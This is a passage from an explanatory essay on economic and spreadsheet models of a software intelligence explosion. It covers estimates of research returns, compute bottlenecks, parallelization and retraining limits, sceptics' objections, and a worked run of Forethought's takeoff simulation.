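A spreadsheet can include a generation time by upgrading the AI workforce only at fixed intervals. In an example with r = 1.2 again, the first month's research doubles efficiency, and improved software starts work at the beginning of each new month. Efficiency reaches about 17,000 times its starting level after nine months, close to when the continuous curve becomes infinite. It passes a million times that level in month 11, compared with 8.3 months when the workforce grows at every doubling, so the delay keeps efficiency finite but postpones this milestone by less than three months.

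Infinity can also disappear from a continuous model if the growth rule changes slightly. Ord calculates the time to infinity by adding up the time that each small gain takes. Under the feedback law that total is finite whenever r is above 1. But suppose growth is proportional to S × log(S), perhaps because each AI researcher learns a little from the others and becomes more productive as their number grows. The total is then infinite, and efficiency grows as an exponential of an exponential. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the power of current capability in his growth equation. That power equals 2 − 1/r in the notation used here, and the two quantities pass 1 together.)

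Ord thinks generation times probably have a floor. An AI system might redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth accelerates while AI takes over the research and generation times shrink, becomes a fast exponential once generation times reach their floor, and levels off as the software nears some ceiling. The feedback law with r above 1 would describe only the accelerating phase.

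### Estimating r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and illustrate it with the American economy, where productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15% from 1948 to 2014, giving an r of about 0.27. The method works best when both quantities grow exponentially, because cumulative research then grows at the same rate as yearly research.

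For software, the best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers record how much each update improves its play, and these gains can be converted into the extra computing time needed for the same effect. Research input is the number of tests run on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the work of Erdil and colleagues, gives an r of 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is just below the threshold but consistent with values above it.

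For other fields, only an average rate of software progress over several years is available. Erdil and colleagues started with a broad range of possible values for these fields, then narrowed it using that rate and the number of authors publishing in each field.

| Field | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Whole American economy | Use of labour and capital | 0.25–0.32 |
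| Computer chess | Computing time for a given strength of play | 0.83 |
| Linear programming, a standard optimisation method | Solving a given problem | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Training computation for a given accuracy | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | Amount of experience needed for a given score | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | Solving a given problem | 3.5 |

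The 90% range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI puts more weight on chess than on the four fields with higher estimates, because those estimates each rest on a single growth rate, which leaves no way to check whether the model fits.

Estimates of r for language models depend on how the modeller measures research input. Ho and Whitfill first used the number of published papers and got a central estimate above 1, higher than for vision or reinforcement learning but very uncertain. They then used OpenAI's staff and spending on computation after November 2022. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year, computation at 1.3 and software efficiency at 1.1. Computation made up about two-thirds of research spending, so they gave it that weight. Combined research input therefore grew at about 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or 0.96.

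That result is uncertain because measurements of software progress are uncertain. Epoch AI's interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year corresponds to continuous rates of 0.41 to 4.2. Dividing these by 1.15 gives an r from 0.35 to 3.6, even if the figures for staff and computation are exactly right.

Forethought also makes a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year, while employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7%, which suggests an r of 4. Eth and Davidson warn against relying on this figure. Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. This is higher than the measured values because the data leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run, each of which might double r. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware.

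If the first doubling takes one month, a millionfold gain takes 3.4 months at r = 2 and about 87,000 years at r = 0.5. A model that allowed this whole range of r could not give a meaningful date for that gain.

### Weak points of the estimates

Research input is hard to define. The number of people working on the leading chess programs grows faster than the number working on all game-playing software, especially when the field is new, and faster input growth means a lower r. Ideas also cross between fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, a way of passing information around a layer of the network, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. A count of papers on language omits that work, and OpenAI's payroll omits academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academia would raise r, because its staff and computation probably grew more slowly than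 those of AI companies.

Counting only researchers can instead make r look too high. If part of the progress came from using more computation for experiments, the naive method attributes that part to researchers, but AI researchers on fixed hardware could not reproduce it.

The American data may not show that research input matters. Research and productivity rose together so closely that, for separating λ from β, the 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation, they couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on productivity. If we assume on other grounds that more research leads to more progress, so that λ is positive, the same data give a fairly precise r of 0.25.

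The choice of output matters just as much, because r depends on the unit. If a modeller replaces S with its square, r doubles. The threshold of 1 applies only when S is proportional to the amount of research AI can supply on fixed hardware. The chess figure comes close to meeting this condition, since it measures the compute needed to run the program. The vision figure measures the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs. An r of 1.4 for training efficiency therefore doesn't directly imply an explosion. Forethought still treats it as a rough sign of one, partly because OpenAI found that the compute needed to train image-recognition systems fell at almost the same pace as the compute needed to run them.

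Even a precise estimate for the past would describe research that grew much more slowly than an AI workforce could. Economists developed the equation for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply them by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ord adds that returns measured over a limited range can't establish whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on returns at every higher level. He considers a measured value above the threshold limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests also tracking whether returns are rising or falling and how short generation times could become.

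### The objection from diminishing returns

David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find as research goes on. Each improvement to a self-improving AI would then take more effort than the last, which undercuts the assumption that its growth would keep accelerating.

The feedback law already includes this effect. In Eth and Davidson's explosion, each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, but progress still speeds up because the workforce doubles. The objection holds only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last. That is true of the American economy, where an r of 0.25 to 0.32 means that each doubling of productivity takes 9 to 16 times as much research as the last.

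It has not been true of computer chips. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson that the cost of computation halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or about five times for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. At r = 5, each halving takes only 15% more research than the last. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they include savings from mass production and workers' experience, not just from research. But even with a large correction, r would stay well above 1.

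The estimates for software fall on both sides of the threshold. They count against the claim that diminishing returns make an explosion implausible, but they don't show that one would happen. Epoch AI concludes that the data are consistent with growth to infinity from software alone but are not strong evidence for it.

Thorstad's objection is stronger against growth that continues indefinitely. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches its effective limits. How much this slows takeoff depends on when r falls. Suppose the first doubling takes one month, and r is 1.2 for ten doublings and 0.8 for the next ten. The first ten take a little over six months and the next ten about 14. All twenty doublings, a millionfold gain, then take about 20 months. That is roughly as long as if r had been 1 throughout, even though r is below 1 for half of the doublings.

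## Computation, experiments and other limits on research

The feedback law counts only researchers, but they also need computation to test their ideas. In a software intelligence explosion, the AI workforce grows as software improves, while the hardware stays fixed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore simulates software progress from both cognitive labour and computation for experiments. Whether progress accelerates at all can depend on how far the growing labour can make up for the fixed computation.

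### Combining labour with computation

Let L be research labour and K the computation available for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. A standard formula in economics, the Cobb–Douglas form, combines them by multiplication:

R = L^w × K^(1 − w)

R is the amount of research, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much labour matters. If w is 0.55, ten times as much labour with the same computation gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as much research. Each further tenfold increase in labour multiplies research by about 3.5 again, so research can grow without limit even if computation stays fixed.

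The constant-elasticity form (often called CES) adds the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between labour and computation:

R = [w × L^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − w) × K^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, this simplifies to R = 1 ÷ (0.5/L + 0.5/K). Ten times as much labour now gives 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8 times as much research. Even infinite labour would remove only the first term, so research can never more than double.

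This kind of ceiling exists whenever σ is below 1. It equals (1 − w)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). With equal weights, that is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when σ is 0.8 and 512 when σ is 0.9. As σ approaches 1, the ceiling disappears and the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. Above 1, labour can replace computation even more easily.

The table shows the results of putting each rule into the feedback law, with r at 1.2, a first doubling that takes one month and computation held fixed. The CES rows use equal weights.

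| Rule | Research from 10 times the labour | Research from 100 times the labour | Time to a 32-fold efficiency gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour alone | 10 | 100 | 4.0 months | 8.3 months |
| CES, σ = 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 6.4 months | 19 months |
| Cobb–Douglas, w = 0.55 | 3.5 | 13 | 7.7 months | 19 years |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 14 months | about 6,500 years |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the general conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, just as when labour is the only input. Under Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1), r × w must exceed 1, so if w is 0.55, r must exceed 1.82. If σ is below 1, research hits its ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers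 could then cause an explosion.

In these conditions, r measures the returns to labour and computation together, as does Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI. Their estimate gives labour a weight, w, of one-third, so under Cobb–Douglas with fixed hardware the figure to compare with 1 is 0.32. Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 already allows for fixed hardware, so multiplying it by w would count the hardware bottleneck twice.

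### Evidence from AI companies' spending

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies reacted as computation became cheaper. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will follow this rule:

log(computation per employee) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of computation) + a constant

If σ is 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computation leads the company to use about 20% more computation per employee. If σ is close to 0, the company barely changes its mix of computation and employees. Whitfill and Wu fitted the rule to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and estimated σ at 2.58, which is well above 1, so computation would not hold back an explosion.

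They then replaced raw computation with the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research computation divided by the computation used to train a company's models. If both grow a hundredfold, the company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

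The two versions give different results because, relative to wages, computation became much cheaper while a full-size experiment became more expensive. Companies bought so much more computation that its share of spending rose, so they were replacing labour with it. Experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than the price of computation fell. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute.

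The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computation at every company, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would give the same σ. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly so, because the assumption makes the number of experiments constant. The 2024 ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation that year and final training runs took 10%.

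Whitfill and Wu say their results were qualitatively similar in every check they ran. However, when they calculated the price of computation differently, the version with raw computation as the input gave a σ of 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1. They also note that adding the size of training runs to the equation changed σ drastically, which shouldn't have happened if raw computation were the right input.

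How much fixed hardware limits research depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict what will work at full size. If AI researchers became better than people at making these predictions, the same hardware would yield more useful experiments each year. A modeller could represent that by letting K grow slowly with software efficiency, even though the hardware is fixed.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* recommends experiments inside AI companies, which could measure σ more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computation. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

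### The strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing between Cobb–Douglas and CES. They work with elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research, and more research produces better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities around this loop gives its strength, and progress accelerates by itself if

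r × (elasticity of research to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

They set r to 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year. They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The last elasticity is then about 6.5, so 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point raises research by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

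The estimate of the actual increase starts in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's strongest model in the comparison, Opus 4.8, scores 16 points higher than the model from then. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. The product of the three elasticities is then about 0.6.

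This calculation could easily come out differently. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only labour, which is one part of research. With a labour weight of one-third under Cobb–Douglas, four times the labour gives 1.6 times the research, or 3% per point, and the loop is about five times too weak. But if efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while research inputs tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which a 9% gain would exceed.

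The feedback loop between AI capability and AI research seems to be getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, though this measures the company's use of AI rather than the benefit. A takeoff model should therefore let the elasticity of research to capability change over time, since a value below the threshold in 2026 could rise above it later.

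#### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop requires only that AI get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, as distinct from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Software efficiency could accelerate while broad capabilities lag, for instance because they need data that better algorithms can't supply. Modellers who date economic change or superintelligence from a single efficiency column assume that broad capabilities rise with efficiency. They can drop that assumption by adding a second column for broad capability, in which each doubling of efficiency adds less than the last.

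Even within AI research, one part can limit the gains from improving another. Suppose a system spends half its computation on each of two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, the other still needs the same amount of computation, so total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts limited in this way, especially for algorithms whose improvements are easy to check.

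If hardware can also grow, there is another feedback loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computation. The extra computation could relieve a shortage of experiments, but probably more slowly than software alone could improve.

### Researchers working in parallel

The exponent λ already allows for duplicated work, but it sets no upper limit on how fast enough researchers could make progress. With λ at 0.4, as in *GATE*, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 16 times as fast, and a million times as many make it 250 times as fast.

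Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers that implausible because, as Ho and Whitfill argued, some steps of research have to wait for others. He proposes that effective research equals either the research inputs or the amount of research that existing tools and coordination methods can absorb at once, whichever is smaller. Developers can raise this limit, for example with better systems for managing teams of AI agents, but doing so is itself a research problem.

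In a spreadsheet, this takes one extra column for the ceiling and a formula that picks the smaller number. In a simple case, λ is 1 and the ceiling rises in proportion to software efficiency raised to the power p. If p is at least 1, the ceiling keeps up with the workforce and nothing changes. If p is lower and the ceiling is what limits research, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − p) times as long as the last. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.9, each doubling is only about 5% shorter than the last, compared with 11% without a ceiling. With p at 0.83, doublings stay the same length, and with p at 0.5, each takes 26% longer than the one before.

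Past growth rates are weak evidence about p. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of inputs, so it has rarely come close to the ceiling. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and notes instantly and start with the same knowledge. He expects easier coordination to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Similarly, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

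In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that parallel agents mainly solve problems faster, and that their ability to solve harder problems soon levels off. He cites OpenAI data showing that the company used 124 times as many tokens (units of text that a model processes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that pattern held as a power law, ten times as many tokens would bring 25% more experiments. These figures don't isolate the effect of parallel work, because a shortage of computation would also limit the number of experiments, and the count leaves out any improvement in their quality.

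Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) describes a similar limit within each generation of models. Agents quickly make the improvements they can, then stall until a stronger model or better surrounding software arrives. In a METR test, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. A spreadsheet could include this as a fixed gain per model generation, so that the pace of progress depends on how often new generations appear.

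### The time needed to train new models

In the basic feedback law, every improvement takes effect immediately, but many improvements help only after developers train a new model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the effect of this delay in two ways, starting from training runs of about three months.

The first estimate starts from Forethought's central guess that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers also have to halve the training time. One doubling of training efficiency achieves this, because it lets them train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace therefore doubles after about six software doublings instead of five. In the feedback law, this is the same as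 lowering r from 1.25 to 1.2.

Forethought's spreadsheet shows a much larger effect. It starts with a newly trained AI that can automate the research and calculates how many months pass before the equations give an infinite value.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first training run took 30 days | Months if it took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
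| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The short calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already brief when the fastest phase begins, but the spreadsheet assumes that training still takes 30 or 100 days when automation arrives. The more sudden the automation, the more retraining delays later progress. Part of the delay also arises because the spreadsheet's version with retraining is set to use half its computation for training, which leaves half as much for finding better algorithms.

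Training time is a kind of generation time. A modeller can include it by making the AI workforce in each row depend on the software that existed when that row's current model began training. If the delay is fixed, Ord's result implies that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time, but in Forethought's version it still can, because better algorithms keep shortening the retraining. Some improvements involve no training delay, including better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways to run an existing model.

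### Algorithms that help only at larger scale

Some algorithms save little computation in small training runs but a lot in large ones. If much of past progress came from such algorithms, that progress depended on growing hardware, and estimates of r from that period would be too high for a period when hardware is fixed.

The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Most of these improvements made less than a twofold difference on their own, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM, the Transformer's main predecessor, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined improvement was 7.9-fold.

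The gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew with scale. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. At the scale of 2017's training runs, the extrapolated gain is about 77-fold. Better balancing model size and training data was the other large gain that grew with scale. Together these two changes account for 88% of the progress that the paper reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolated from much smaller ones.

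Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates what this would mean for the doubling time, using figures from an earlier version of that paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved about 21,400-fold along the path that training runs took, but only 155-fold with computation held at a small fixed level. The doubling time is about 7 months in the first case and 13 months in the second. If research input grew at the same rate in both cases, r is almost half as large in the second, for example 0.65 instead of 1.2. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, so without that invention the doubling time would be far longer.

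Davidson accepted in November 2026 that scale-dependent algorithms count against an explosion, but argued that the effect is probably small. The studies above compare new algorithms with very old ones across an enormous increase in computation. He suspects that AI companies instead compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's. In that case, the algorithms from both years use Transformers, so the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM doesn't affect the comparison.

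Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 and another with three times as much computation in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 3.3 times as much computation as the company used in 2026. At the scale of the 2025 run, the new algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of only 2.5. Using the lower figure reduces r by about a quarter, much less than the longer comparison implies. That would still lower r from 1.2 to 0.9, which changes the result from an explosion to a fizzle. The importance of the correction therefore depends on how far r is above 1. Davidson is guessing at the companies' method, and he asks them to publish the fixed-scale comparison.

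A simple model can include the effect by estimating past software growth at a fixed training scale and calculating r from that. This assumes that researchers with fixed hardware would find the same kinds of algorithms as before. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they might not, because companies may have found algorithms suited to large training runs in anticipation of doing them, and would look for different ones if hardware stopped growing. Forethought adds that each increase in scale might make new algorithms available, so if an explosion began with much more hardware, there could be more left to discover than we would expect from past rates.

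### Which parameters the sceptics would change

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, expects rapid progress but no explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will keep weakening the self-improvement loop. He argues that adding more agents produces more repetition, which in a model means a lower λ. He also expects research to become harder as systems grow more complex, which means a lower r.

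His objection to automated research itself is that agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many goals at once. A modeller could represent this by lowering the elasticity of research to AI capability, or by limiting the share of research tasks that AI can do, as Tadepalli does.

Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential. Linear progress in software efficiency corresponds to an r of 0.5 in the feedback law, but linear progress on a benchmark index that rises by a constant amount with each doubling of efficiency corresponds to an r of 1.

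In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He used the model from Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough figures put the loop less than a factor of two short. Giving labour a weight of one-third in research, as above, is enough to produce a gap at the low end of his range. Naam's case therefore depends heavily on the elasticity of research to AI capability, and his argument that progress needs ever more resources would also lower r. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view of r, finding that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last. As with Thorstad's objection, this rules out an explosion only if the resources required grow faster than the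 AI workforce can.

Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's later measurements contradict this for Anthropic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with the length of research tasks that AI completes inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A constant gap of that size would set a growth model's starting point back by about five doublings of task length. But Naam found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which would also mean a lower growth rate.

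Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, would move the elasticity of research to capability in the opposite direction. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years because in AI research, as in mathematics, a system can check its results and practise thousands of times. Lambert would reply that the results a system can check are too narrow. If Patel is right, AI could supply far more research labour than people do, but on fixed hardware the AI researchers would still have to share the same computation for their experiments, and σ would determine how much the additional researchers helped.

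## Starting speed, stopping point and the bounds they give

The feedback law gives the length of each doubling relative to the last, but not how long the first doubling takes or where growth stops. A modeller needs both to put any bound on takeoff. In August 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden included both in a model for Forethought. The model starts when AI takes over all AI research and follows software progress on fixed hardware. It extends Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which asked whether progress would accelerate, and estimates how fast and how far it could go.

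Davidson and Houlden gave each of the model's four inputs a range, then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges (Monte Carlo simulation).

| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys of researchers and a simple formula |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, adjusted |
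| Distance to effective limits, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning, plus guesses |
| Discount for parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumed values |

To get their median r, they started with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4, made adjustments like Eth and Davidson's, and also lowered it to account for returns that worsen over time.

The discount p is the number of times the pace of software progress doubles if the number of AI researchers doubles overnight. It is unrelated to the exponent p in Trammell's ceiling. Its median value is 0.3, which is λ, the exponent for duplicated work (0.6), multiplied by labour's weight in research (0.5). At that value, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 23%. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the 0.6.

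### The starting speed

"Full automation" could mean a few AI researchers or a billion, so the speed-up depends on the definition. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 equally capable AI systems can replace each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900 but speeds up progress by much less.

One estimate uses the Cobb–Douglas form. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. If they also think 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by a further factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking doesn't lead to duplicated work. Together, these make progress about 15 times as fast.

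The other estimates come mostly from asking people. Five AI researchers put the overall speed-up at between 2 and 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this to 10 for software, which they assume drove half of recent progress. When the same researchers estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the result was 28. *AI 2027*, a takeoff scenario published in 2025, derived a speed-up of 21 from researchers' estimates that they would progress 40% slower with a tenth of the computation. Its source-by-source analysis gave 5 for AI that matches the best programmers and 417 for AI that exceeds the best researchers.

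The chosen median of 8 is lower than most of these figures. Davidson and Houlden set it low because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easiest improvements before full automation. Doubling the initial speed-up makes everything in the model happen in half the time.

### The stopping point

Software can't improve forever, since no program could make a pocket calculator do the work of a top scientist. To estimate how far software is from its limits, Davidson and Houlden first compare AI training with human learning. They assume that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 operations over 30 years. If the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train and, once trained, does as much as a person with the same amount of computation, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. They widen this estimate of four orders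 of magnitude to a range of two to six.

They then list ways to improve on human learning and guess the gain from each.

| Possible improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data, since the brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years | 10–100,000 times |
| A larger share of data relevant to the job | 3–10 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from biological constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain | 3–100 |
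| Combining the changes that make some people more able than others | 3–10 |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3–30 |
| Direct sharing of internal states between copies | 3–10 |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

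Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software is about 12 orders of magnitude from its limits. The estimate adds the same 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to a slightly larger gap between AI and human learning, so it is not independent support.

Past progress doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell a hundredfold in three years, and found no example of a much larger gain over any period. But that figure measures the fall in computation needed to reproduce an old capability, while the model depends on how far capability can rise with the same computation. Progress in reproducing an old capability probably stops much sooner, because any given capability must take some minimum amount of computation to train.

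### One run by hand

Each row of the model is one doubling of software, and a modeller fills in the next row in four steps:

1. Double the level of software.
2. Add the length of the current doubling to the elapsed time.
3. Multiply that length by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next doubling.
4. Reduce r by its starting value divided by the total number of doublings between the start and the effective limits.

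The third step is the feedback law with the discount p, which equals 1 in the basic version. The fourth step makes r fall by equal amounts until it reaches zero at the limits, where further progress is impossible.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months, by Forethought's definition of a doubling, which counts capability gains as well as efficiency. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shorten that to six months to include improvements made after training, and halve it because more efficient training also produces more capable AI. A speed-up of 8 then shortens the first doubling to three-eighths of a month, or 11.4 days.

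Software doubled four times a year and supplied half of all progress, so a year of overall AI progress is worth eight software doublings. Davidson and Houlden treat one order of magnitude as one year of overall progress, which puts the median limits 11 years, or 88 software doublings, away. Their paper converts years at four doublings each, but those are doublings of effective compute, each worth two doublings of software. Counting them as software doublings would put the limits only 44 doublings away, too few for the paper's result for ten years of progress, which takes 80.

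With all four inputs at their medians, the first exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(−0.05) = 0.966 times as long as the first. r falls by 1.2 ÷ 88, from 1.2 to 1.186. The table shows the later doublings.

| Doublings completed | r | Length of the next doubling | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 11.0 days | 0.4 |
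| 2 | 1.17 | 10.7 days | 0.7 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 4.7 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 9.7 days | 7.3 |
| 35 | 0.72 | 17 days | 11.7 |
| 44 | 0.60 | 43 days | 19.3 |

The first year contains about 35 doublings, or 4.4 years of progress at the recent overall rate. Almost all of this comes from the initial speed-up. The feedback makes progress at most a third faster, and this peak comes after 15 doublings. After that, r is below 1 and progress slows.

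The run never gets close to the limits in practice. After ten years it has completed about 59 of the 88 doublings, and the last doubling alone would take longer than the age of the universe. In this model, the distance to the limits mainly determines when progress starts to slow.

### The simulated results

The table shows the share of Forethought's simulated runs that reached each result.

| Progress at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
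|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 57% | 41% |
| Ten years or more | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round these to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and say that at most one significant figure deserves attention. Three years of progress is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or about the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. By their rough calculation, the median *AI 2027* scenario has ten years of progress in 13 months, so their model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

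One reader of the paper reran the model to see which inputs produce these figures. If r stays at 1, making three years of progress in one year requires an initial speed-up of more than 6. The median initial speed-up is 8, and r is slightly more likely than not to start above 1, so the chance of three years of progress in one year is somewhat above half.

Ten years of progress requires both a high r and distant limits. When the reader removed the limits, the chance of that much progress rose to about 60%. Keeping the limits but fixing the starting r at 3.6 also gave about 60%. When either a low starting r or the limits could prevent it, but r stayed constant until software hit the limits, the chance was 33%, close to 0.6 × 0.6. Letting r fall gradually lowers the chance further, to about 20%. Davidson agreed with this explanation.

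Davidson and Houlden also tested two variants. The first adds retraining from scratch, using the short calculation described earlier, in which the pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five. The chance of three years of progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without, and the chance of three years of progress in four months was 41% either way. Retraining makes so little difference partly because it makes both the acceleration and the later slowdown more gradual. As progress slows, developers have time for longer training runs, which soften the slowdown.

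The second variant, the gradual boost, has AI take over research bit by bit while computation grows in the background. The main conclusions held, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose. Davidson explained that the variant leaves out two adjustments he had made in the main model. There he had lowered r and the distance to the limits, because gradual automation uses up easy improvements before full automation arrives. Removing these adjustments raised the chance by more than the gradual structure lowered it. With the same inputs in both versions, the gradual one gives a slower takeoff.

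### From a range to a bound

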